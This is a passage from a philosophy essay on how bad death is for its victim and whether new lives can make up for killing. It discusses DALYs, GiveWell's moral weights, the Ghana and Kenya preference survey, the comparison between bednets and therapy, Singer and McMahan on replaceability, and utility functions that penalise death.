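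This is a simple version of the deprivation account. It treats every missing year as a year of full health and compares the victim's life with an ideal one, rather than with the life the victim would otherwise have had. Ana would have lived 50 more years, but her death counts as 59.2 lost years. McMahan's Joe, who had two months to live when the bus hit him, is counted as losing slightly more than Schmoe because he was half a year younger. This badly overestimates what Joe lost in the accident. But the study is meant to compare diseases across the world, and using local life expectancies would make a child's death count for less in places where deaths from other causes are common.

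In the early rounds, researchers weighted years of life by age, partly because young adults support children and the old. A year lived at age *x* had a weight of 0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*), which rises to about 1.5 at 25 and falls to 0.7 by 70. The researchers also discounted future years by 3 per cent a year. The reference life expectancy was then 82.5 years for a newborn girl.

| Age at death | Early rounds, for a girl or woman | 2019 round |
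|---|---|---|
| Birth | 33 | 88.9 |
| 10 | 38 | 79.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 59.2 |

A 3 per cent discount alone would nearly remove the difference between the newborn and the 30-year-old, reducing the 2019 figures to about 31 and 28.

The study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 round. Critics had objected to valuing years of life by people's usefulness to others, and to valuing health less because it comes later. The researchers decided to measure lost health and let others judge its value to society. Neither adjustment belongs in an estimate of Ana's own loss, because the support she would have given her children is a benefit to them, and a good year at 79 adds no less to her life as a whole than a good year at 31.

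Stillbirths count as no years lost. GiveWell (2020), a charity evaluator, objects that a death late in pregnancy therefore scores zero while a death just after birth scores almost the maximum. The deprivation account does not explain this jump, because a foetus a week before birth has as many years ahead of it as a newborn. The zero comes from a separate decision about whose deaths to count. Plant, McGuire and Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effects on wellbeing, point out that starting the count at a different point would only move the jump.

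To include illness, researchers also count years lived with disability, multiplying each year by a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a condition as bad as death. GiveWell uses a weight of 0.237 for clubfoot in both feet, so fifty years with the condition count as 11.9 years lost. Researchers add the years lost to illness to the years lost to death to get the total in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs.

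### Why being dead scores zero

Health economists also use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which measure health gained instead of health lost. A year in full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0, so two years at 0.5 are worth one QALY.

Researchers often find the values in between by asking members of the public to trade length of life for health. If someone thinks ten years with an illness are as good as eight healthy years, a year with that illness scores 0.8. If they think the ten years are no better than dying at once, a year with the illness scores 0.

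Some conditions seem worse than being dead, but people can't show this by giving up years of life when they have only ten to give up. One solution is to imagine ten healthy years before the ten years of illness. Someone who thinks those twenty years are only as good as six healthy years followed by death would give up four of the ten healthy years to avoid the illness. Each year of illness then scores (6 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.4.

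The people who answer these questions compare possible futures and aren't asked how well a dead person is doing. The score of zero for being dead is therefore a convention, not a finding about the dead. If we added 0.3 to every score, including the score for being dead, Ana's fifty missing years would score 1.1 each if she lived and 0.3 each if she were dead. The totals would be 55 and 15, and the difference would still be 40. Zero is convenient because economists then have nothing to add for the years after a death.

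Scoring a particular illness the same as being dead is a judgement about when a life is no longer worth continuing, not a convention, and it can be mistaken. Plant and colleagues cite a study of elderly Swedes in which the standard scores put 1.8 per cent in states worse than death, yet 45 per cent of that group called themselves happy or fairly happy. DALYs avoid negative scores by making death the worst possible state, but Plant and colleagues think this is implausible too, since a life of unrelenting torture could be worse than death. Treating death as the worst state would also mean that an assisted death could never benefit anyone.

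### GiveWell's weights by age

GiveWell compares health programmes with programmes that raise incomes, so it needs a common unit. It gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell (2025) publishes these values for preventing a death:

| Age of the person saved | Value |
|---|---|
| Newborn | 84 |
| 1 to 4 | 127 |
| 5 to 9 | 134 |
| 40 | 86 |
| Over 80 | 12 |

GiveWell's 2020 moral weights valued preventing a stillbirth at 33.4. In its values for deaths at different ages, answers from about 70 of its largest donors count for 60 per cent, years of life lost for 30 per cent, and the views of one staff member, which were close to the staff median, for 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, has adopted GiveWell's approach to deaths at very young ages in place of the DALY figures.

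To see how steeply the weights discount a newborn's future, we can divide each one by the years of life lost according to the 2019 reference table. A newborn gets about 0.9 units for each year lost, a five-year-old 1.6 and a 40-year-old 1.7, so a newborn's year counts for a little over half as much as a 40-year-old's. This discount is much milder than the 0.05 we used earlier to illustrate the time-relative interest account. But GiveWell did not derive its weights from that account, and the donors may have had other reasons for their answers.

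The weights also lead to a result like the one in Millum's hospital example, where the hospital should prevent one newborn's blindness before saving another's life. GiveWell values preventing a year of full disability at 2.3 units, a figure it calculated only from people aged 10 and over. The disability weight for blindness was 0.6 in 2008, though it has since changed. With that weight, preventing 65 years of blindness from birth would be worth 0.6 × 65 × 2.3, or about 90 units, compared with 84 for saving a newborn.

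GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and says it grew out of ad hoc projects instead of a clear rationale. In early 2019 its weights came from staff, who valued preventing a child's death at 48 and an adult's at 85. Later that year GiveWell set both at 100, mainly because of a survey in Ghana and Kenya.

### The survey in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell wanted to know what people like those its programmes serve would choose, so it paid the research organisation IDinsight to ask them. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 1,820 people in poor households in four regions. Average consumption was 329 dollars a person a year, and fewer than half of the respondents could read and write.

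Interviewers first described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years. They asked what people would pay, in instalments, for a medicine or vaccine that cut their own risk by 5 in 1,000, and what they would pay to cut a child's risk by the same amount. The average for oneself was 393 dollars, adjusted for local prices. Dividing by the reduction in risk gives the "value of a statistical life":

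*393 ÷ 0.005 ≈ 78,600 dollars*

For a child under five the figure was about 93,000 dollars, or 1.2 times as much, and for an older child it was almost the same as for an adult.

The interviewers then asked people to imagine making decisions for their community, and to choose between programmes that saved different numbers of people at different ages. The same population now gave much more weight to the young. With saving a child under five set at 1, saving someone aged 5 to 18 counted as 0.79, someone aged 19 to 40 as 0.11, and someone over 40 as −0.71. Redfern and colleagues do not take the negative value to mean that saving people over 40 would be bad. The statistical model produced it because many respondents chose the younger group however many older people the other programme would save. In interviews, nobody argued that older lives had negative value. People said that the young had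 not yet had their share of life, or that the weakest need protecting.

In the last set of questions, respondents chose between saving more children and giving 1,000-dollar cash transfers to poor households. By the central estimate, saving one child was worth 91 transfers, but 38 per cent of respondents would not give up a life for any number of transfers. Some of them doubted that the cash would be distributed or spent properly. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that about a quarter of respondents still refused when IDinsight tried improved methods in Kenya in 2025.

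There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. The payment estimates include only the 63 per cent of respondents who passed all the checks on whether they understood small probabilities. People first offered a 10 in 1,000 reduction in the risk of death were willing to pay 668 dollars, while people first offered 5 in 1,000 would pay 452. Doubling the reduction raised the payment by only about half, so the calculated value of a life falls from 90,000 dollars with the smaller reduction to 67,000 with the larger.

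In *Measuring people's preferences*, IDinsight combined its methods into single estimates of $65,906 for a death under five and $40,721 for a later one. GiveWell did not adopt these estimates directly. It noticed that in the detailed results, seven- and eight-year-olds were valued far above children of six or nine, probably because the samples were small. It also suspected some people gave the answers they thought they should. For its 2020 weights, GiveWell used years of life lost in place of the survey results, because the two curves looked broadly similar.

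### Bednets or psychotherapy

Plant and colleagues tested how much the choice of philosophical theory matters to a donor. In 2022 they compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated nets, with StrongMinds, which treats depression through group therapy. They measured the effects of both in wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs). One WELLBY is a one-point gain for one year on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale.

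A gain from 4 to 5 is worth one WELLBY wherever the scale's neutral point lies. To value a whole extra year of life, however, an evaluator has to say which score marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Plant and colleagues assumed that nets save one life for every 3,000 dollars, that the average victim is 20 and would have lived to 70, and that this person's life satisfaction would have been 4.95. On the deprivation account, the gain from preventing a death is then:

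*(4.95 − neutral point) × 50*

With a neutral point of 0, saving the average victim produces about 248 WELLBYs, or 83 for every 1,000 dollars spent on nets. Nets also spare families grief and raise later incomes, which adds about 7, for a total of 90. StrongMinds produced an estimated 77 WELLBYs for the same money, so nets did slightly more good. With a neutral point of 5, saving the average victim would be slightly bad for that person, and nets would produce only about 6 WELLBYs per 1,000 dollars, all from the effects on grief and income.

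The grief estimate is probably too high, as Plant and colleagues admit. It counts the grief that a rescue prevents now but leaves out the grief when the same person dies later.

On the time-relative interest account, they counted a death as steadily worse up to the age at which someone becomes fully connected to their future. They tried several ages from 5 to 25. A five-year-old with 65 years to come loses the equivalent of 65 years if that age is 5, 21 years if it is 15, and 12 years if it is 25. The choice greatly affects the value of nets, because 58 per cent of the people malaria kills are under five. Therapy was better than nets on every version, by between 1.1 and 12.5 times. On the Epicurean view the victims lose nothing, so the only benefit of nets is the 7 WELLBYs from their effects on grief and income, and therapy was about 12 times better.

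GiveWell replied with its own analysis in 2023. It used the deprivation account and a neutral point of 0.5, and concluded that nets produced 70 WELLBYs for every 1,000 dollars and StrongMinds only 17. The main disagreement was about how much good therapy does. The Happier Lives Institute, which had estimated 77 in 2022, put the figure at 62 when it replied to GiveWell in 2023, and a 2024 update to its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) gives 40. If we leave its 2022 figures for nets unchanged, we can calculate how low the neutral point must be for nets to do more good on the deprivation account:

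| Estimate for StrongMinds | WELLBYs per 1,000 dollars | Nets do more good if the neutral point is below |
|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute, 2022 | 77 | 0.7 |
| Happier Lives Institute, 2024 | 40 | 3.0 |
| GiveWell, 2023 | 17 | 4.3 |

An Epicurean should still choose therapy on all three estimates. For almost everyone else, the choice depends on facts about therapy as well as on philosophy. Suppose a donor thinks the deprivation account with a neutral point of 0 and the Epicurean view are equally likely. The average for nets is then about 48 WELLBYs, which is less than the first estimate for therapy but more than the second.

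There is little evidence about where the neutral point lies. Plant and colleagues found three estimates: about 2 from a British survey of 75 people, 0.56 from a survey of 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, and 2.5 from preliminary results for 600 people in the United States, Brazil and China. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3. A neutral point of 5 would therefore imply that the average Rwandan would be better off not living another year at that level, which is a strong reason to doubt either the 5 or the use of life satisfaction to measure welfare.

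### What public judgement can establish

Other surveys also find that people give priority to the young, but how much priority varies. Redfern and colleagues cite a review of studies in rich countries, where people valued reducing a child's risk of death at 1.2 to 3 times the same reduction for an adult. A small pilot in Bangladesh found no difference. In an earlier Bangladeshi survey, people chose between programmes saving different age groups, and the estimates for older people were again negative. The study concluded that respondents cared more about saving years of life than about saving lives.

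These answers are relevant to how a government or charity should spend money, especially when they come from the people it is trying to help, but they are weaker evidence about how much death harms the victim. Someone might choose to save a child out of fairness, because the child has had less life, or for the sake of other people, because they expect the child to support a family one day. In either case, they could still believe that Ana and the child would lose the same amount by dying. GiveWell noticed that its donors gave extra weight to people between about 10 and 60, and suggested that this makes sense because people of those ages are most likely to have dependants.

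The answer also depends on how researchers ask the question. In Ghana and Kenya, a young child counted for 1.2 times as much as an adult when respondents were paying, and about nine times as much as an adult under 40 when they were choosing for the community. These answers probably measure different things, because if both measured the harm of death, at least one would have to be badly wrong. What parents will pay depends on what they can afford, while a choice for the community also involves fairness.

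Surveys can still test claims about what people believe. McMahan and Millum, for example, rely on the claim that most people think an infant's death is less bad than an older person's. GiveWell's donors seem to share that view, since they valued preventing a newborn's death less than an older child's. Respondents in Ghana and Kenya ranked children under five above every other age group, but IDinsight did not ask them about newborns separately. The under-five group includes four-year-olds, who already have friends, memories and plans for tomorrow, so the answers do not show whether respondents would reject a discount for newborns' deaths, which is where McMahan most needs it.

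## Deciding whether a new life can make up for a death

A charity that prevents a death adds years of life to the world, and so does a clinic that helps a couple have a child. If these years count equally, a birth could make up for a death. To test this, suppose that someone can create a woman called Bea by killing Ana in her sleep. Bea's life will contain 45 units of welfare, 5 more than Ana loses. Bea cannot exist unless Ana dies, and the killing affects nobody else.

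| | Ana's lifetime welfare | Bea's lifetime welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lives to 80 | 64 | Bea never exists | 64 |
| Ana dies at 30 and Bea replaces her | 24 | 45 | 69 |

On the total view, the replacement is better, because 69 is more than 64. Welfare counts equally on this view whether it goes to existing people or comes with new ones. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, note that creating someone with a lifetime welfare of 100 is better on this view than raising an existing person's from 1 to 100, which adds only 99. On the prior-existence view, the only welfare effects that give us reasons are those on beings who exist or will exist whatever we do. Ana exists whether or not anyone kills her, but Bea's existence depends on the killing, so only Ana's loss counts and the killing is wrong on this view.

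If Ana is replaceable, creating someone like Bea can morally offset killing Ana. Whether Ana is replaceable depends on whether the welfare in a life we create counts in favour of creating it, not on whether welfare consists of pleasure or of fulfilled preferences. The 40 and 45 units could be either, so a hedonist and a lifetime preference theorist will both prefer the replacement if they hold the total view, and both forbid it if they hold the prior-existence view. But in three editions of *Practical Ethics*, published between 1979 and 2011, Singer argued that preferences do make a difference, because people want to go on living.

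### Singer's two kinds of value

Singer thought only beings that are not self-conscious are replaceable. At first he applied this to animals, but by 1985 he accepted that it must also hold for human foetuses and newborns at a similar mental level. Many people vilified him for this.

According to McMahan, Singer's argument relies on two kinds of value. One depends on preferences, so it is bad to thwart Ana's desire to go on living. The other is impersonal: happy experiences make the world better whoever has them. Singer thought a hen has no desire to go on living, so in his view killing it removes only impersonal value, which another hen can restore. Ana's death also thwarts her desire to live, and Singer thought a new person's birth could not make up for that.

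The argument requires that creating a happy being does some good. Singer pointed out that we seem to do something bad when we knowingly create a miserable being, which makes it hard to explain why creating a happy one isn't good. He also relied on two cases from Parfit. In one, somebody could easily correct a genetic defect in a foetus, giving the future child a longer and better life, but doesn't bother. In the other, somebody could easily arrange for a different, better-off child to be born instead of a worse-off one, but doesn't bother. Parfit thought the two people acted equally wrongly. Singer inferred that benefiting someone by creating them can matter as much as benefiting someone who already exists.

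McMahan objects that in Parfit's cases the number of people is the same whichever option anyone chooses, whereas replacing Ana creates an additional person. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Each choice provides sixty years of good life, but it is hard to believe we have equally strong reasons to do each. Parfit never claimed that we do. His cases therefore do not show that even hens are replaceable.

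### Hart's objection and the debit view

In the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer accepted that other people's desires could outweigh Ana's desire to live. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart, reviewing the book, asked why new desires, created to replace hers, could not outweigh it too. If Bea would want to live as much as Ana does and would fulfil more of her own desires than Ana would, a utilitarian who adds up fulfilled preferences seems to have a reason to replace Ana.

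Singer answered with what he called the debit view. He thought we welcome a new desire only if it helps us get something we already want. We do not, for example, make ourselves thirsty because there will be plenty of water to drink. Creating a desire is therefore like entering a debt in a moral ledger, and fulfilling the desire only cancels the debt. On this view, however many desires Bea fulfils, they cannot make up for the desires that Ana's death leaves unfulfilled.

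For example, Ana had 16 units of desire at 30, so killing her leaves a debt of 16. If Bea fulfils all but 5 units of her own desires, she leaves a debt of 5, and the replacement scores −21. This scoring protects Ana, but creating Bea would score −5 even if nobody had to die. Almost everyone leaves some desires unfulfilled, so having a child would nearly always be wrong.

To avoid this, Singer counted the impersonal value of happiness, and perhaps of love, friendship and knowledge. If Bea's happiness is worth 45 units, creating her scores 45 − 5 = 40, so having a child can be good. But McMahan argues that Singer then has to choose between protecting Ana and allowing people to have children. Killing Ana loses 40 units of happiness and thwarts 16 units of desire, a total of −56. Creating one person like Bea does not make up for that, but creating two does, because −56 + 80 = 24.

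Singer could give frustrated desires more weight. If they count five times as much, killing Ana scores −120 and creating Bea scores 20, so it takes seven new people to outweigh Ana's death. If they count nine times as much, creating Bea scores 45 − 45 = 0, so creating her is no longer good. To deny that any number of new people could make up for Ana's death, Singer would have to say that no amount of happiness can outweigh a frustrated desire, and then Bea's 5 units of frustration would make it wrong to create her.

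McMahan also rejects the debit view itself. He accepts that it fits conditional desires such as thirst, but denies that it fits categorical desires, which give people something to live for. We begin life with no desires, so if fulfilling a desire only brought us back to neutral, preferences could never make anyone's life better than neutral or worth living. Fulfilling our desires also uses them up, so we need new ones for our lives to stay good.

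Singer could say that Ana already has a general desire to keep forming new desires, and that each new desire helps satisfy it. McMahan asks why she would want this if fulfilling the new desires would do her no good and forming them would risk frustration. He also quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought being without some of the things we want is an indispensable part of happiness.

These objections will not persuade minimalists, who already deny that any life can be better than neutral. But Singer wanted to say that creating a happy person does some good, so he could not answer the objections that way.

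Singer later gave up the preference account for hedonism. In 2014, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek discussed replaceability as hedonists, but McMahan found the discussion brief and inconclusive. McMahan thinks the change doesn't affect what Singer can consistently say about replacing people, because a hedonist can also either count or ignore the welfare of people who exist only because we create them.

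### Counting only people who will exist anyway

The prior-existence view protects Ana however many people could replace her. It also protects the hen, because hatching another doesn't compensate the one that dies. The view fits what many people think about having children, too. In Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994), Broome describes a couple who remain childless because their lives will be slightly better that way. Few people would think the couple were ignoring a reason to have a child, even if the child would have been happy. Jan Narveson said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

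Narveson argued that one state of affairs can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Existing is not better for Bea than never existing, because if she never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was worse. But the same reasoning applies to a miserable life. Suppose a couple would enjoy a pregnancy a little, but the child's life would contain nothing but pain, worth −30 units. The child will not exist unless they create it, so the prior-existence view gives them no reason to refrain for the child's sake. Singer and McMahan consider this unacceptable.

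One repair is to count the bad lives we create and ignore the good ones. But suppose every child has a 1 per cent chance of a life worth −30 units and a 99 per cent chance of one worth 45. The chance of a bad life counts for −0.3 and the chance of a good one for nothing, so each birth makes things worse on average. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill imagine a world in which nearly everyone has an excellent life but a rare disease makes a few lives not worth living. If good lives count for nothing, an empty world would be better. It would also make no difference whether we created people with wonderful lives or the same number with lives that were only just good.

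Broome found a further problem with comparing two outcomes by looking only at the people who exist in both. In one of his examples, parents with one child are deciding whether to have a second:

| | First child's welfare | Second child's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One child | 5 | Never exists |
| Two children, treated unequally | 6 | 1 |
| Two children, treated equally | 4 | 4 |

Having two children and treating them unequally is better than having one, because the first child gets 6 instead of 5. Having one child is better than having two and treating them equally, because the first child gets 5 instead of 4. But if there are going to be two children, it is surely better to treat them equally, since they then have 8 units between them instead of 7 and neither does badly. Each option is therefore worse than one of the others, so the three cannot be ranked from best to worst. Broome concludes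 that the principle is false, because "better than" cannot be circular any more than "taller than" can. One could still use the principle as a rule about what to choose, without claiming that the chosen option is better, but one would then have to explain why we should choose that option and what to do when all three are open.

### Whether people are containers of welfare

Singer said that the total view treats sentient beings like receptacles for something valuable, such as pleasure. On this view, it does not matter if one breaks, as long as its contents can be poured into another without spilling. Many people reject utilitarianism because it seems to treat us this way.

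In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell defends utilitarians against this charge. He agrees that it would be perverse to relieve someone's pain just to reduce the amount of pain in the world, without caring about the person. But he argues that utilitarians can say the pain matters because it is bad for that person.

A consequentialist might still care only about total value. Chappell imagines one called Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people. Because the total will be the same whoever she saves, she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. He thinks this is a moral mistake. She should want each of them to live for that person's own sake, and so feel torn between two equally strong reasons. On this view, when we harm one person to give another a larger benefit, we should still regret the harm, although we have nothing to regret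 when we spend 5 dollars to earn 10.

In *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), Chappell quotes Seth Lazar's objection that the view under attack is a straw man. Total welfare consists of individual people's welfare, so it is hard to see how anyone could value the total for its own sake without valuing each person's share. But the example of money suggests that this is possible, since someone whose savings consist of banknotes can care about the sum without caring about any particular note.

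A utilitarian can therefore value Ana as an individual and not just as a container for welfare. But this changes only how the killer should feel about killing her. Someone who values Ana's welfare and Bea's separately, but gives them equal weight, still finds that losing Ana's 40 units and adding Bea's 45 produces a net gain of 5. They will therefore replace Ana, although they will regret her death.

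### Giving Ana's loss more weight

Chappell responds differently to cases in which a slightly happier substitute replaces someone in the prime of life. He suggests that death is bad both because it prevents future goods and because it thwarts important plans and projects. If thwarting Ana's plan to write a novel adds 6 units to the harm, the net value of replacing her is −46 + 45 = −1. Unlike a fixed harm added for every death, this extra harm depends on what the death interrupts, so some deaths may involve none. A preference theorist who has already counted the novel in Ana's 40 units cannot count it again.

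The extra harm also cannot be very large. A child who has ten happy years and then dies painlessly with plans unfinished still seems to have had a life worth living. If thwarted plans were bad enough to outweigh those ten years, it would have been better for the child never to have existed. So the extra harm may prevent a replacement who gains 45 units from making up for the death, but probably not one who gains 100.

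A more promising approach is to distinguish reasons that concern a particular person from reasons that do not. Chappell points out that if Bea never exists, there is no one for whose sake we should have created her. Our reason to create her must therefore be impersonal, perhaps that the world would be better with another happy person in it. We have the same sort of reason to keep Ana alive, since she would have fifty good years, but we also have a reason to do so for her own sake. Chappell has since proposed adding the two together, which gives us some reason to have happy children and a stronger one to help people who already exist. Misery also matters impersonally, so we have a reason not to create the miserable child.

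Suppose the two reasons are equally strong, so that Ana's units count double. Replacing her with Bea then scores −80 + 45 = −35, which blocks the killing. But replacing her with two people like Bea scores −80 + 90 = 10, which permits it. A heavier weight only increases the number of new people that it takes:

| Weight on Ana's loss | Ana's weighted loss | New people needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
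| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 80 | 2 |
| 10 | 400 | 9 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 89 |

An infinite weight would protect Ana from any number of replacements. But it would apply to her smaller losses too, so a pinprick to Ana would outweigh the creation of a billion happy people.

The weight also makes the ranking depend on when we make it. Once Bea exists, we have a person-directed reason to care about her as well. Someone looking back would double both figures, getting −80 + 90 = 10, and conclude that killing Ana made things better. To avoid this, a defender of the weight has to say that the correct weights are those that applied when the killer chose.

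Other attempts to favour existing people also have problems. *Life Extension versus Replacement*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether it is better to give an existing person another hundred years or to create someone who will live for a hundred. The opening post summarises a 2008 paper of the same name by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who considers a rule that compares totals and then penalises any outcome that makes existing people worse off. According to the summary, he finds so many problems with the rule that it ends up unworkable.

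One participant prefers to average welfare over everyone who ever lives, including the dead. If Ana and Bea are the only people, the average is 64 if Ana lives to 80 and (24 + 45) ÷ 2 = 34.5 if Bea replaces her. Adding more people like Bea would never raise the average above 45, so even a million of them could not make up for Ana's death. But one person with 110 units in Bea's place could, because the average would then be 67. Another participant objects that, on this view, someone with a good life on a distant planet would make the world worse if that life was below average. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill point out an even stranger consequence. If the only person in the world were in agony, creating a million people in very slightly less agony would improve the world.

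### A rule against killing

McMahan thinks we have a stronger reason to satisfy existing interests than to produce the same benefits by creating someone, but he recognises that enough new people could outweigh this reason, however strong it is. He therefore adds a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. The constraint limits what we may do to bring about a better outcome, so it can forbid killing Ana even if a hundred people like Bea would replace her.

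McMahan thinks extreme circumstances could in principle override the constraint, but that this would never happen in practice. He also believes that such constraints are weaker for beings with lower moral status, and may not apply to foetuses at all. Because he thinks hens, foetuses and newborns have only a weak time-relative interest in their futures, he accepts that some of them can be replaceable. Many people already think that if a foetus has an incurable condition that would make its life short and poor, the woman has a reason to end the pregnancy and conceive another child. McMahan argues that anyone who thinks this about a foetus late in pregnancy should, to be consistent, think the same about a less developed premature baby.

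People who accept the constraint have to give up utilitarianism, because they must sometimes refuse to bring about the better outcome. The constraint also doesn't change how the total view scores outcomes. If a blood clot kills Ana and Bea comes into existence as a result, nobody has violated the constraint, and the total view still ranks this above Ana's living to 80. A rule against killing also doesn't help someone who must choose between saving the 20-year-old and creating a person who will live to 60, since neither option involves killing. McMahan needs the extra weight on existing interests to explain why we should save the 20-year-old.

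### Replacing everyone

If one person is replaceable, so is everyone else. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) describes a case in which someone can painlessly kill every human or every sentient being on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total welfare would be greater, perhaps only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right, because it holds that we should produce the greatest total welfare. It also implies that it would be right to kill and replace the inhabitants of a paradise without any suffering if their replacements would be a little happier.

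A utilitarian who objects to killing one person can usually point to the grief and fear it would cause, but if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to grieve or be afraid. Counting existing people double would not protect them if the population replacing them were large enough. The prior-existence view would still forbid the killing.

Dale Jamieson discussed this objection to utilitarianism in 1984, but few philosophers have mentioned it since. Far more have argued that negative utilitarianism, which tells us only to minimise suffering, implies that we should destroy the world. Knutsson aims to show that this is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, because it faces a similar objection that is at least as strong. If the new population had more suffering than the old one but also much more happiness, traditional utilitarianism would favour the replacement and negative utilitarianism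 would forbid it.

Knutsson finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happiness. He compares the first kind of killing to putting down an injured animal or to a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. But the animal's death spares it pain, and the attacker has made himself a threat. Neither is true of most of the people who would die if someone destroyed the world.

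Some utilitarians accept that others should take our place. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö calls our individual deaths instrumentally valuable because they make room for new generations. He imagines genetically improved people and later artificial intelligences living much better lives than ours, and says we should rejoice with those who will replace us. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind and, as far as Knutsson knows, has not written in favour of killing everyone. Gradual replacement differs importantly from killing, because people who live out their lives before others succeed them do not lose the years that Ana loses.

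Utilitarians can also reply that killing is unlikely to produce the best results in practice. A killer might kill Ana but fail to create Bea. Since Ana loses 40 units and Bea would gain 45, the killing raises the expected total only if the chance of creating Bea is above 40 ÷ 45, or about 89 per cent. Someone planning to replace everyone would also face strong resistance, and might achieve more by cooperating with others. Knutsson accepts that such considerations count against killing, but he thinks they support both kinds of utilitarianism. These considerations also might not apply to a sufficiently powerful and confident person.

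R. M. Hare argued that people usually produce better results by developing firm moral habits than by calculating the consequences of each act. A person with the right habits would refuse to kill Ana even if the calculation favoured it. Knutsson replies that, on Hare's theory, killing everyone would still be the right act whenever it had the best results, even if a person with good habits would refuse. The best habits may also differ between people. If enough welfare were at stake, it might be best for a president or a dictator to be prepared to kill everyone.

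## Writing the answer as a utility function and testing it

A rule against killing Ana forbids the act but leaves the scores at 69 with Bea and 64 without her. Anyone who thinks the world is worse when Bea replaces Ana has to change the function that produces those scores. In the formulas below, *W* is a person's lifetime welfare, counting only pleasures and pains so that thwarted desires can have their own term. Unless otherwise specified, the sums run over everyone who ever lives.

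### Why the present state is not enough

The simplest utility functions depend only on the state of the world at one moment, meaning who is alive and how well they are doing. They ignore the past, much like a process with the Markov property, in which what happens next depends only on the present state.

Suppose that in one history Ana lives for thirty years and then someone kills her in her sleep. In another, her parents decide not to have a child. On the morning after the killing, the same people are alive in both histories and are faring equally well, so a function of the present state gives the same score whether Ana was killed or never created. The score would also be the same whether Ana survived the night or another woman, also at 0.8 units a year, replaced her.

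Adding up the scores of all the moments ranks the history with the killing above the history without Ana, by 24 to 0, because it includes her thirty good years. If we instead compare each choice with its alternative, her parents forgo 64 units by not having her, while the killer destroys only 40. Yet most people think the killing is far worse. The sum is also the same for one person who lives for eighty years as for two people who live for forty years each, one after the other. To tell these histories apart, a function has to depend on which years belong to whom.

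Lifetime totals reflect this, but they don't show why a total is low. Ana's 24 units could also belong to someone who lived to 80 at 0.3 units a year. *Repugnance and replacement* applies this point to a standard comparison in population ethics. In one world, a million people have lifetime welfare of about 100 each. In another, those million and 99 million others have 3 each. On the total view, the second world is better, with 300 million units instead of about 100 million. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. As *Population Ethics* states it, for any world there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. A total of 3 could mean that the first million grew poor, which is probably what readers picture, or that someone killed each of them before the age of four and replaced them.

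### The plain sum, and a term for thwarted desires

The total view needs no term for death:

*score = sum of W*

It already counts Ana's death as a loss of 40 units, so it fails to protect her only when someone like Bea takes her place.

The next function subtracts *D*, the strength of the desires that a person has at death and that a longer life would have fulfilled:

*score = sum of (W − D)*

Suppose *D* is 6 if Ana dies at 30, when her novel is unfinished, and 0 if she dies at 80. Her death at 30 is then a loss of 46 units, which is just enough to rule out replacing her with a 45-unit life, as before, but not with a 60-unit one.

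Most people who die old also have unfulfilled desires. If *D* would be 4 for Ana at 80, her thwarted desires add only 2 units to the case against killing her without replacing her. But if Bea replaces her and also dies with *D* at 4, the term still adds 6 units to the case against the replacement, because one more person dies with unfulfilled desires.

A killer can exploit this function by first drugging Ana to remove her plans. *D* is then 0, so replacing her with a 45-unit life scores 69 again. Defenders could count the desires Ana had an hour earlier, but they would need to explain how far back to look, and why losing a desire through a change of heart last year should count when losing it to a drug this evening should not.

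### A fixed penalty for each death

A simpler way to make death itself count is to deduct the same amount, *k*, whenever someone dies:

*score = sum of W − k × number of deaths*

With *k* at 10, the scores are:

| History | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lives to 80 | 64 − 10 | 54 |
| Ana dies at 30 and nobody replaces her | 24 − 10 | 14 |
| Ana dies at 30 and a 45-unit life replaces hers | 24 + 45 − 20 | 49 |
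| Ana dies at 30 and a 60-unit life replaces hers | 24 + 60 − 20 | 64 |

The penalty rules out replacing Ana with a 45-unit life, since 49 is less than 54, but not with a 60-unit life. If nobody replaces Ana, killing her still lowers utility by only 40 units, as it did when annihilation counted as a fixed harm, because she will die once in any case.

This is true of everyone. If all people die exactly once, the number of deaths equals the number of people who ever live, so the formula becomes:

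*score = sum of (W − k)*

The penalty for dying is therefore a penalty for being created. It counts against the history in which Bea replaces Ana only because that history contains two people instead of one.

*Population Ethics* gives the same function in another form. If *N* people live with average welfare *Q*, the world's value is *N × Q* on the total view and *N × (Q − α)* on a critical-level theory, where *α* is the welfare a new person must exceed for creating them to make the world better. Setting *α* equal to *k* gives the formula above. Someone who adds a fixed penalty for death therefore also adopts, perhaps without meaning to, a theory about how many people there should be.

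### What the charge costs

To protect Ana from better replacements, we have to raise the charge, and that makes more lives count as bad to create. Bea can make up for Ana's death only if her life contains more than 40 + *k* units, while creating anyone improves the score only if their life contains more than *k*:

| Charge per person | Bea's life must contain more than | Shortest life that breaks even, at 0.8 a year |
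|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 units | None |
| 10 | 50 units | 12.5 years |
| 24 | 64 units | 30 years |
| 60 | 100 units | 75 years |

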